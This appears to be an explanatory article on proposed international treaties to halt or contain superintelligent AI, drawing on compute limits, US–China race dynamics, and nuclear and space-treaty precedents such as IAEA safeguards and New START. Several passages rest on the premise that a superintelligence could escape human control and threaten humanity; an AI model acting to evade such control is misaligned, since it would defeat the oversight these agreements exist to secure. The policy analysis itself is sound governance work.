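# International agreements to govern the building and containment of superintelligent AI

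## Superintelligence, the actors involved and the job an agreement would do

An international agreement on superintelligent AI would set rules among states on whether anyone may build AI that outperforms people at every kind of mental work, and on how to keep such a system under control if someone does. No such treaty exists as of December 2026, but there are drafts, a newly agreed dialogue between the United States and China, some national measures, and a long record of treaties on other dangerous technologies.

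One of the most detailed drafts is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants development halted. The paper defines superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. This excludes a program that beats every chess player, or a model that proves hard theorems but does other mental work worse than people. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would match humans at all cognitive tasks. Scher and colleagues expect AGI to come first, and their draft would stop development before then, because an AGI able to do AI research could speed up the making of its own successors.

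### How developers build a model

Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose models at any given time. Developers train a model by using chips to process huge quantities of data and adjust the model's weights, the hundreds of billions or trillions of numbers that determine how it behaves. Running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task is called inference. Because training and inference are separate processes, a rule against training need not stop people from using existing models.

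Engineers do not write a model's weights by hand, and nobody can yet tell from the weights with any certainty why the model made a particular choice. This is a large part of why Scher and colleagues doubt that developers could control a superintelligence. The weights are also stored as a file, so anyone who copies the file has the model, and no government can recall the copy.

Compute, the computing power used for training and inference, is much harder to copy. Training compute is measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip, is rated at roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. At that speed, one H100 would need over 120 years to do the work, so developers run thousands of chips at once. Since chips differ in power, regulators would count them in H100-equivalents,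 so a chip twice as powerful would count as two. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025. Most proposals for limiting AI start from this hardware because it is expensive, specialized and hard to hide.

### Two meanings of "super intelligence"

In late September 2026 President Trump ordered US agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI, in their official documents. The order borrows the definition of artificial intelligence already in US law, which covers any "machine-based system" that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives set by people, as Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. This definition is broad enough to include a spam filter, so SI is not a separate category for especially powerful systems. The order does not change statutes, which still use "artificial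 intelligence", and officials use the new term inconsistently. For example, the State Department's page on Pax Silica, its initiative on the AI supply chain, uses both terms. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*.

The confusion already appears in diplomatic texts. After Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Washington that month, each government published its own account of what they had agreed. The American account announces a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents". Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House also said both sides had agreed to use the new term. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *China and the United States Reach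 Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), calls the same items an "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents", and none of its eight points concerns terminology. The two governments have agreed to talk about AI in general, and neither text mentions limiting superintelligence in the researchers' sense.

For now, spelling is a fair guide to which meaning is intended. Researchers and companies mostly write "superintelligence", and the US government "Super Intelligence". A treaty drafter couldn't rely on spelling, because a ban on "super intelligence" that used the executive order's definition would also outlaw spam filters.

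### Who controls what

The United States and China matter most because most frontier developers work under their jurisdiction. Each government can license, inspect or forbid what those developers do at home, and the United States also restricts the export of advanced chips. The companies (including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in the United States and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China) hold the model weights and employ the people who know how to build better models. The companies also know what their unreleased models can do, often well before any government does.

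Neither power controls the whole supply chain for AI chips. Nvidia designs most of the leading chips in the United States, TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, ASML in the Netherlands builds the lithography machines that TSMC depends on, and South Korean firms supply much of the memory. So few firms can do each step that tracking new chips looks feasible, provided that their home governments take part. China is building up its own suppliers, especially Huawei, and its progress weakens the other countries' leverage.

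Most other states have no frontier developer, but they can host data centers, buy chips and take in a company that wants to escape rules elsewhere. The United States and China are both courting them. Asia Times (2026) reported that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. Scher and colleagues expect that a coalition led jointly by the United States and China could bring in nearly all other states by offering security and access to AI infrastructure, with sanctions as a fallback. They offer little evidence for this forecast beyond the two countries' influence.

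Space agencies and launch firms belong on the list because they control the launch of orbital data centers, which are satellites or groups of satellites carrying AI chips. An inspector can open a satellite and count its chips before launch, but would need a spacecraft to do so afterwards.

### Why neither side stops alone

Suppose each of the two governments can either restrain its developers or let them race. Each government ranks the four outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), and the American ranking comes first in each cell.

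| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **US races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Both governments prefer joint restraint to a joint race. But a government that expects its rival to race does better by racing too, because it gets 2 instead of 1, so a race that neither side wants can continue. The better choice depends on how much each government trusts the other. If we treat the ranks as amounts and let *p* be the chance that the other side restrains, restraint is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*) and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Restraint is worth more only when *p* is above one half. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, or assurance game, and good inspection does much to solve it because it raises *p*.

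The table assumes that racing alone to superintelligence is worse than joint restraint, but this is contested. It holds if the winner can't control what it has built. A government confident of keeping control would prefer a solo victory, which swaps the 3s and 4s and turns the game into a prisoner's dilemma. Racing then scores one point higher whatever the rival does, so even proof that the rival has stopped gives a government no reason to stop. An agreement would then need penalties large enough that the chance of detecting a cheat, multiplied by what the cheat would lose, exceeds that one point. At the other extreme, a government convinced that any superintelligence would kill everyone, whoever built it, has nothing to gain from racing. The amount of enforcement a treaty requires therefore depends on how hard governments believe AI is to control.

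The race also has more than two players, since companies within one country face the same problem among themselves. Scher and colleagues note that Elon Musk has indicated he joined the race believing it would happen without him. They conclude that stopping the race would take coordination among all the relevant companies and governments.

### How long a lone pause would last

Scher and colleagues roughly estimate that if the United States paused alone, it might have around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If the United States and China both paused without worldwide enforcement, it would probably take a couple of years for the next developer to catch up.

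Measurements since then broadly support the six-month figure. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into a single index of capability, finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with lags ranging from four to 14 months. Epoch AI also reports that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. This is a less direct measure of the Chinese lag because, although many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, the two categories are not the same. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, suggested in late November that the Chinese lag could grow to as much as nine months under pressure from export controls and a crackdown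 on distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another.

Other reports make the two countries look almost level. Stanford's AI Index put their top models 2.7 percent apart, as Caixin Global (2026) reported in April, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a figure of around 3 percent in October. These are differences in test scores, and a small difference can correspond to a lag of months. On Epoch's index, the four-month lag of open-weight models corresponds to 8 points, about 5 percent of the roughly 152 points that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scores.

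A more serious difficulty is that all these figures apply to a world in which American companies keep advancing. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer argue that what matters is how the gap would change if the United States slowed down. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, which rests on domestic chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States through means such as smuggled chips, distillation and espionage. Distillation can help a follower reach the level of a paused American frontier but helps much less in going beyond it. A pause combined with better security might therefore hold for longer than six months, though nobody has measured how much longer. Scher and colleagues also do not claim to know how far today's frontier is from superintelligence, so a rival that catches up has not necessarily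 built anything catastrophic.

### The case against binding rules

Sceptics dispute the premise because they think that superintelligence is remote or that talk of extinction overstates what software can do. Scher and colleagues support their case with a 2023 survey of researchers from leading AI conferences, in which 38 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome once AI outperforms humans at all tasks. Most respondents, however, put the chance below 10 percent.

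Another objection is that, although there may be a danger, nobody understands it well enough to legislate. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous capabilities, and they set their limits low for that reason. The drawbacks of a halt are easier to foresee. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it would forgo useful AI, give up the American lead, burden industry, risk leaking secrets to inspectors and open some paths to authoritarian abuse. The US government leans towards the sceptics on regulation, though not necessarily on the danger. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of June 2026, rejects "overly burdensome regulation" in its opening lines.

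The reply is that societies already take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely than 10 percent, in nuclear power for instance. The comparison is imperfect because nuclear engineers can calculate much of their risk from the failure rates of pumps and valves, whereas the 10 percent is a summary of opinions. Still, a state that waits for proof may get it too late to act, so uncertainty on this scale is a reason to adopt limits that the parties can loosen or tighten as they learn more. A government that dismisses the risk of extinction may still want limits because it worries about cyberattacks, biological weapons or a rival's sudden military advantage.

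### Treaties, promises, laws and contracts

A treaty is a written agreement between states that is binding under international law, but only on its parties, the states that have accepted it. The US Constitution requires a two-thirds vote of the Senate for a treaty. A political commitment is a promise between governments without legal force, so it is quick to make and easy to abandon. The outcomes Trump and Xi reached in September seem to be political commitments. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists them, including the AI dialogue, as "deliverables and understandings".

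Domestic law can bind people and companies directly, which treaties don't, but it generally applies only within the country and the next legislature can repeal it. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence in September 2026 (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026), which would become domestic law if Congress passed it. The June executive order is milder. It told agencies to develop a voluntary framework for AI companies to disclose their models, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

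A contract binds whoever signs it, and a court can enforce it. A chip maker could oblige its buyers to report where the chips are, or a launch firm could refuse to carry undeclared ones. Company pledges are looser. Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* that technology executives signed their own accord on the day of the order. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Unless such an accord gives somebody the right to sue, a company can abandon it with little more than damage to its reputation.

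### What an agreement has to do

The parties first have to choose an aim, since a treaty meant to stop superintelligence for decades needs different rules from one meant to slow its arrival or to share control of it. They then have to turn that aim into limits that an inspector can check, such as a ceiling on training compute, although compute is an imperfect proxy for danger. A rule that only banned superintelligence itself would not be such a limit, because the system would already exist by the time anyone could test for a breach.

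States would sign the agreement, but companies build the models and increasingly own the rockets, so each government has to bind its own firms by law. Every party also needs a way to verify that the others are complying, or *p* in the table stays too low for restraint to make sense. If the agreement permits some advanced work, it has to contain that work by keeping the weights inside a supervised facility and the system under human control. The parties also have to settle in advance how they will enforce the rules against a violator, and enforcement has to be fast because a lead is measured in months.

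## What nuclear treaties offer as a precedent

Governments have attempted most of these tasks before, with nuclear weapons. Their first attempt came less than a year after Hiroshima, when only one country had the bomb, and it was more ambitious than any agreement they have reached since.

### The Baruch Plan

*The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946), which Bernard Baruch presented for the United States at the new UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946, proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage every nuclear activity that could threaten world security. Only the Authority could make fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that fuels a bomb) in dangerous quantities or do research on nuclear explosives. States and companies could do safer work, such as making medical tracers, under the Authority's license.

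Most of the design came from the Acheson-Lilienthal report, which consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer had written for the State Department that March. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a history of the episode written with AI in mind, explains that the consultants thought inspection alone would fail. International ownership makes inspection easier because if only the Authority may run an enrichment plant, any other plant is a violation, whatever its stated purpose. The consultants also wanted to spread the Authority's plants across several countries, so that no government would gain a large advantage if the scheme collapsed and each seized the plants on its own soil.

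Baruch's main addition was punishment. He estimated that a government that seized one of these plants could have a bomb within 12 months. That left little time for debate in the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a decision, so he insisted that "there must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements".

The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only after the control system was working. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that the plan started with a survey of Soviet resources, so the Soviet Union would have revealed secrets before the United States gave up anything, and the United States could have walked away halfway through with little to lose. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would ban nuclear weapons and destroy them within three months, and according to OSTI's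 *International Control*, a US government history, they would consider how to ensure compliance only afterwards. His proposal also kept the veto. In December ten members of the commission voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then kept the plan from going further.

A fairer sequence probably wouldn't have saved the Baruch Plan. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on documents in Stalin's files, recounts that in August 1945 he started a crash program to build a bomb. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the program. Stalin did approve a proposal for permanent international inspection, but only within the Security Council system. Zaidi and Dafoe think the negotiations had several causes of failure that would each have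 been enough, since by mid-1946 the US administration had also lost hope and was negotiating for propaganda. They add that abolishing the veto would probably have achieved little, because the only real sanction against a great power was the threat of war.

Any AI agreement would face the same problem of sequence. A deal that opened China's data centers to inspectors while keeping its developers seven months behind would look to Beijing much as Baruch's survey looked to Moscow. But a lead of a few months may be easier to give up than the one Baruch had in mind, since he thought another country might need several years to build a bomb.

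### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, had a more modest aim than Baruch's, which was to stop the number from growing. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which covers those four and the United States. The full text is in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN's disarmament office, and six of its eleven articles contain the bargain:

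- **Article I:** The nuclear-weapon states may not transfer nuclear weapons to anyone, or help a state without them to make or acquire them.
- **Article II:** All other parties promise not to make, receive or seek help in making nuclear weapons.
- **Article III:** Those other parties accept safeguards on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities. No party may supply them with such material, or with specialized equipment for making it, unless safeguards apply.
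- **Article IV:** Every party keeps an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and those with the technology undertake to share it.
- **Article VI:** All parties undertake to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament. The article sets no deadline.
- **Article X:** A party may leave on three months' notice to the other parties and the Security Council if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardized its supreme interests. It must describe the events, but nobody else has to agree with its judgment.

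An AI agreement could easily adapt the benefits in Article IV of the NPT by offering access to models and chips to countries that give up frontier development. The treaty's inspections would be harder to adapt, because the NPT requires them only of states without nuclear weapons, whereas an AI agreement would have to inspect the countries leading in AI.

The NPT is also very hard to amend. An amendment needs the votes of a majority of the parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party then on the governing board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the treaty's inspectorate. That is tolerable for a treaty about plutonium, whose physics doesn't change, but a treaty that limits training compute would need a quicker way to revise those limits.

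### Safeguards, step by step

Under safeguards, a state first tells the IAEA what nuclear material it has, where it is, and how each facility is designed. Iran, for example, has declared 22 facilities and one smaller location.

The operators then keep accounts, much as a bank does. They divide each plant into areas, record everything that enters or leaves an area, and periodically measure what is there. The IAEA checks the books and makes its own measurements. For each period the accountants calculate the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

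MUF = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

If every measurement were perfect, any nonzero figure for material unaccounted for (MUF) would mean that material had gone missing or somebody had made a bookkeeping mistake. But scales and chemical tests have errors, so the accountants compare the MUF with its expected uncertainty. In a plant handling 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, a 1 percent error is 80 kg, enough for several bombs. Counting is much easier at a facility that keeps its material as separate items, such as sealed fuel assemblies.

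Between visits, seals show whether anyone has opened a container, and cameras record any movement. The IAEA calls this "containment and surveillance", a narrower meaning of containment than keeping an AI system under human control. Inspectors then visit to count items, take samples and check the seals. They know the usual tricks, which the IAEA lists in its *Safeguards Glossary* and which a company could also use to hide AI chips: falsifying records, replacing fuel with dummies, or borrowing material from another plant during an inspection.

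The agency's staff report serious problems to its 35-country Board of Governors. The Board can find a state in non-compliance and refer the case to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions. Any permanent member of the Council can veto those sanctions, which is the problem that worried Baruch.

### How eight kilograms sets the inspector's calendar

To decide how often to inspect, the IAEA starts from the "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount of nuclear material that might be enough to make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacturing. It is 8 kg for plutonium. For highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20 percent uranium-235, it is 25 kg of uranium-235, the amount in about 28 kg of uranium enriched to 90 percent or 125 kg enriched to 20 percent.

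The agency next estimates how long a state would need to turn the material into metal bomb parts, assuming the state has already built the workshops and tested the process. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the resulting rule that detection time should roughly match this conversion time.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Usual interval between checks |
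|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg plutonium or 25 kg uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, as pure compounds | same | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in spent reactor fuel | same | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20 percent | 75 kg uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

In the top row, the time between inspections only loosely matches the time needed to make weapon parts. A state that diverted plutonium metal the day after an inspection could finish the parts well before the next one, although it would still have to assemble the weapon.

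The same reasoning applies to chips. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. A thousand H100s running at their rated speed would pass that total in about 12 days, while 16, the most the draft allows outside monitored facilities, would need about two years. Real training is slower than the rated speed, so both figures are minimums. Based on these figures, an inspector worried about a thousand missing chips should probably visit every week or two, while a handful of missing chips is much less urgent.

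The comparison with nuclear treaties is weak when it comes to setting a threshold. Physicists know roughly how much plutonium it takes to build a bomb, but nobody knows how much compute it takes to build a dangerous model, and the amount falls as algorithms improve.

### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Accounting for declared material does not detect material that a state never declares. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq, an NPT party under full safeguards, had been running a large secret program to enrich uranium. Part of it was at Tuwaitha, where IAEA inspectors had regularly checked a small stock of declared fuel but had looked only in the buildings that Iraq had listed.

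The IAEA responded in 1993 with a program to check whether declarations were complete as well as correct. In 1997 this led to the Model Additional Protocol, a template for a further agreement between the agency and each state. A state that accepts it reports on much more of its nuclear industry, including research and the manufacture of equipment, and gives inspectors access to more places at short notice. The agency can draw what it calls the "broader conclusion", that all nuclear material in a country remains in peaceful use, only if the state has both agreements in force. It first drew this conclusion in 1999.

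The Additional Protocol is voluntary, and the states that most need checking can refuse it. Iran stopped applying it in February 2021, and the IAEA now declines to give assurance that the country has no undeclared nuclear material. An AI agreement that allowed inspections only at declared data centers would repeat the mistake in Iraq, so its drafters would want an equivalent of the protocol in the original text.

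### Inspections between rivals

The arms treaties between Washington and Moscow are a closer model for the United States and China, because they had the two leading powers inspect each other. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 abolished a class of missiles. Each side could make 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five. Each side also stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories to check what left it. The same arrangement would suit a chip factory.

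START, signed in 1991, allowed each side 28 inspections a year. New START, in force from 2011, limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and allowed 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at other sites. Every missile had its own identifying number, and the inspectors chose which one to examine. The host country could cover the warheads so that inspectors could count them without learning their design. AI companies would want similar protection, since an inspector who can read a model's weights can also steal them.

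Inspections under New START worked while both governments wanted them. They stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023. In September 2025, Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the numerical limits for another year if the United States did the same, but his offer didn't include inspections. The treaty allowed only one extension, which the parties had used in 2021. It expired on 5 February 2026, ending the last binding limits on the world's two largest nuclear arsenals.

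### What happened when states resisted

The NPT has a better record than its crises suggest. When governments first discussed it, forecasters expected 25 to 30 nuclear-armed states within 20 years, according to doc.surf's encyclopedia entry *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*. Today there are nine. The treaty doesn't account for all of the difference, because American security guarantees also persuaded several allies to forgo nuclear weapons.

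North Korea is the only party to have announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It joined in 1985, and in 1992 inspectors found that its plutonium did not match its declaration. In March 1993 it gave the required three months' notice, then suspended it a day before the withdrawal would take effect. It expelled the inspectors in December 2002 and announced the following month that only one day of the notice period remained. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), the United Nations doesn't recognize the withdrawal as legitimate, but this dispute made little practical difference. The IAEA referred the case to the Security Council in February 2003, and the Council imposed no sanctions until North Korea tested a bomb in October 2006. A delay of three and a half years would be far too long for AI.

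Iran has stayed in the treaty but shut inspectors out of most of its facilities. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance over undeclared material and activities. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, the United States joined in on 22 June, and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors. By November its inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities, the head of the IAEA (2025) told the Board. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reported in mid-November that inspectors had visited only the Bushehr power plant since that attack.

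The missing material is well above the threshold for concern. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a June report to the Board, put Iran's stock at 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent when the first attacks began. That stock contained up to 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The uranium was a pure compound with a conversion time of one to three weeks. Inspectors should check such material every month, but they have not seen it for almost a year and a half.

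Iran told the IAEA that it could not discuss resuming inspections while the US president was threatening further attacks, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026). It also complained that the United States was offering up to $20 million for information on its nuclear program, and asked the IAEA to keep its information confidential. Western governments call this stonewalling, and a state with something to hide would make the same argument. But the fear isn't absurd, because an air force could use the locations a state declares to inspectors to choose its targets. Resolutions of the IAEA's member states describe attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities as violations of the UN Charter, but they did not prevent the 2025 attacks on Iran's facilities. A party to an AI agreement would have the same worry about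 a register of its data centers.

The case also partly tested Baruch's idea of punishment without a veto. UN sanctions on Iran returned in September 2025 under a 2015 Security Council resolution that restored them automatically unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A veto could not stop their return, although Russia and China dispute that it was valid. *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2025), by France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, noted that six resolutions with legally binding restrictions had returned. The sanctions have not got the inspectors back into the bombed sites.

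Iran then became the main obstacle at the NPT's review conference, which ended in New York on 22 May 2026. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* describes four weeks of talks that produced no agreed document, for the third conference running. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) names the Iran conflict as the primary cause. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* reports that the United States insisted on criticizing Iran in the document, which Iran refused to accept. It also reports Iran's objection that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its facilities. Russia had blocked agreement in 2022 over a Ukrainian nuclear plant it occupies, and the United States in 2015 over a proposed conference on the Middle East. The treaty remains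 in force, but the need for consensus gives every party a veto, and a body that had to update limits on AI could not work that way.

### Are chips like plutonium?

Chips resemble fissile material in the ways that matter most for accounting, since they are scarce and easy to count. They are easier to track than plutonium in one respect. Each chip is a separate object that can carry a serial number, so a missing chip can't be explained away as measurement error. Chips also go out of date within years, while plutonium remains usable for far longer than any government lasts. If the parties tracked all new chips, the ones they had missed would matter less over time.

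Nuclear accounting methods wouldn't detect the theft of model weights. They work for nuclear material because it can't be in two places at once, so a thief who takes 8 kg leaves the stock 8 kg short. Someone who copies a model's weights leaves the original file in place, so an inventory would show nothing missing. An agreement could therefore count chips the way inspectors count nuclear material, but it would have to protect weights the way governments protect secrets, by preventing the first theft.

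AI's civilian uses also make it harder to restrict than nuclear technology. Iran's Bushehr reactor runs on uranium enriched to 4.5 percent, and a bomb normally needs about 90 percent, so an inspector can learn a lot from a sample. The same AI chips that answer customers' questions could train a forbidden model. Inspectors would therefore have to establish what the chips are doing as well as where they are, which takes other methods. Restrictions would also cost more, because AI is already used throughout the economy, while nuclear energy had almost no commercial use in 1946.

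Zaidi and Dafoe list further differences, most of which make AI harder to govern. Nuclear tests are easy to detect from abroad. Atomic bombs had destroyed two cities before anyone negotiated over them, whereas the worst accidents predicted for AI are still theoretical. They also argue that extra warheads add little once a country can reliably retaliate after an attack, while no comparable plateau is known for AI. That plateau made it easier for the United States and Russia to settle for 1,550 warheads each. Two governments with equally capable AI might each still expect a decisive advantage from improving theirs a little more.

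States controlled and paid for nuclear technology in its first decades, but private companies lead in AI. The NPT is still a partial precedent because Article III applies safeguards to peaceful nuclear activity on a state's territory, "under its jurisdiction, or carried out under its control anywhere", whoever owns the plant. Similar wording in an AI agreement could cover a data center that a company builds abroad or launches into orbit, if a government has authority over the company and is willing to use it.

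## What space treaties offer as a precedent

Space law takes state control further than the NPT does, because it makes governments answer for what their private companies do in space. Governments also wrote most of it before anyone could do the things it covers. The Outer Space Treaty set rules for Moon bases in 1967, two years before the first person landed there, and nobody has built one yet. Rules on superintelligence would also have to be written before anyone can build it.

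### Why rivals signed early

The superpowers took ten years to agree on a space treaty. According to the US Department of State's *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*, the United States proposed international checks on the testing of space objects in 1957. The Soviet Union, which was testing its first intercontinental missile and about to launch Sputnik, refused. For several years it insisted that any limits on military uses of space come with the removal of American missile bases abroad. It dropped that demand in September 1963, shortly after both countries had signed a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. A month later the UN General Assembly unanimously called on states to keep weapons of mass destruction out of space, and in December it adopted a declaration of legal principles. The treaty made these political commitments binding, and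 several of its articles repeat the declaration almost word for word.

By then neither side had much to lose by keeping nuclear weapons out of orbit. Buono's *The Province of All Mankind*, a history of American space policy, describes the test that did most to make such weapons less appealing. In July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton bomb about 400 km above the Pacific. The Earth's magnetic field trapped electrons from the blast, and the radiation endangered satellites used for communication, navigation and weather forecasting. American plans for satellites that would drop bombs never got past the design stage. The Soviet Union developed an orbital bombardment system but abandoned it without ever putting a warhead in orbit.

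The Moon was a bigger prize, and nobody knew which country would reach it first. The Space Review argues that President Lyndon Johnson was considering cutting space spending to pay for the Vietnam War, while his intelligence services were telling him the Soviets were on track to reach the Moon. He therefore offered a deal in which neither country would own the Moon, whichever got there first.

We can put rough numbers on that choice. Suppose a government values owning the Moon alone at 10, its rival owning it at −20, and a deal under which nobody owns it at 0. If the government refuses the deal and has a chance *q* of winning, its expected value is 10*q* − 20(1 − *q*), or 30*q* − 20. It should sign unless *q* is above two thirds, and in the mid-1960s neither government had good reason to be that confident of winning.

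The race to superintelligence also has no winner yet, but it is less even. An American government that trusted its lead of about seven months might put its chance of winning, *q*, above two thirds and refuse a treaty, unless it doubted that it could control the superintelligence it built.

Signing the Outer Space Treaty early meant accepting general wording. In his *Special Message to the Senate on Transmitting the Treaty on Outer Space*, Johnson (1967) predicted that countries' capabilities in space would "multiply far beyond our comprehension today". He called the treaty an interim achievement and warned against mistaking it for a final one.

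### What the treaty bans

The Outer Space Treaty, the first of the five space treaties collected in *United Nations Treaties and Principles on Outer Space* (United Nations, 2002), has only 17 short articles. Article II prohibits "national appropriation" of any part of space by a claim of sovereignty, use, occupation or any other means.

Article IV restricts weapons much more strictly on the Moon than in orbit. On the Moon and other celestial bodies, it forbids military bases, weapons tests and maneuvers. In orbit, it forbids only nuclear weapons and "any other kinds of weapons of mass destruction", a phrase the treaty doesn't define. The article allows ordinary weapons in orbit. It also allows a nuclear missile to cross space on its way to a target, because the missile isn't placed in orbit. Haqq-Misra (2023) points out in *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty* that the space-based missile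 defenses the United States proposed in 1983 would not necessarily have broken the rule.

A government could argue that Article IV already covers a dangerous AI system in orbit because the system is a weapon of mass destruction, but it would have little to support the argument. In *Visionary Versus Reactionary*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, Bratu and Azcárate Ortega (2025) found no legally binding rules that explicitly deal with the use of AI in space.

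### Who answers for a private company

Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty is the part an AI agreement could most usefully borrow. It gives states "international responsibility for national activities in outer space", including those of private companies, and requires "authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party". A government can't excuse a company's violation on the grounds that the company is private. Under the same rule in an AI agreement, a company's forbidden training run would count as a breach by its government, even if the government knew nothing about it.

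The rule depends on how seriously each government takes it. Haqq-Misra notes that launching states do authorize missions, but that nobody has settled what continuing supervision of a long mission involves. Some companies may come to know more about their technology than the officials supervising them, which is already true of frontier AI. *The Outer Space Treaty Won't Save Us From Ourselves* (Barentine and Venkatesan, 2026) argues that the US government is giving way to commercial operators on supervision. Barentine and Venkatesan are astronomers who have watched satellites crowd the sky, so they aren't neutral, but US supervision matters because the country accounted for more than half of launches to low orbit in 2025.

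Article VII makes a state liable for damage if it launches an object, pays somebody else to launch it, or provides its territory or facilities for the launch. When a company based in one country launches from another, its home state can be responsible under Article VI and the host state liable under Article VII. This overlap gives victims more than one government to pursue and makes it harder for a company to escape the rules by moving its launches abroad, unless it finds a country outside the treaty.

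Under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty, the state that registers a space object keeps "jurisdiction and control" over it, so a satellite full of AI chips would remain under some country's law. The Registration Convention, in force since 1976, requires each launching state to keep a register and send the UN the object's designation, date and place of launch, basic orbit and "general function". When several states take part in a launch, they choose one to register the object.

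Entries under the Registration Convention are much less detailed than a nuclear declaration to the IAEA. A state supplies them "as soon as practicable", which can be after the launch, and it does not have to list what the satellite carries. If an AI agreement copied the convention, inspectors would learn that a data center existed and roughly what it was for, but not how many chips were in it.

### Consulting and visiting

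Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty requires states to avoid "harmful contamination" of celestial bodies and adverse changes to the Earth's environment from material they bring back. It defines neither term, and scientists have since written more specific guidelines on planetary protection. A state must also consult others before an activity that it has reason to believe could cause "potentially harmful interference" with their peaceful work in space. Other states may request consultation if they expect such interference. But the state planning the activity judges its own risk, and after consulting, it can proceed even if the others object. Under a similar rule, an AI developer would have to consult other states about a project it considered risky, but wouldn't need their permission.

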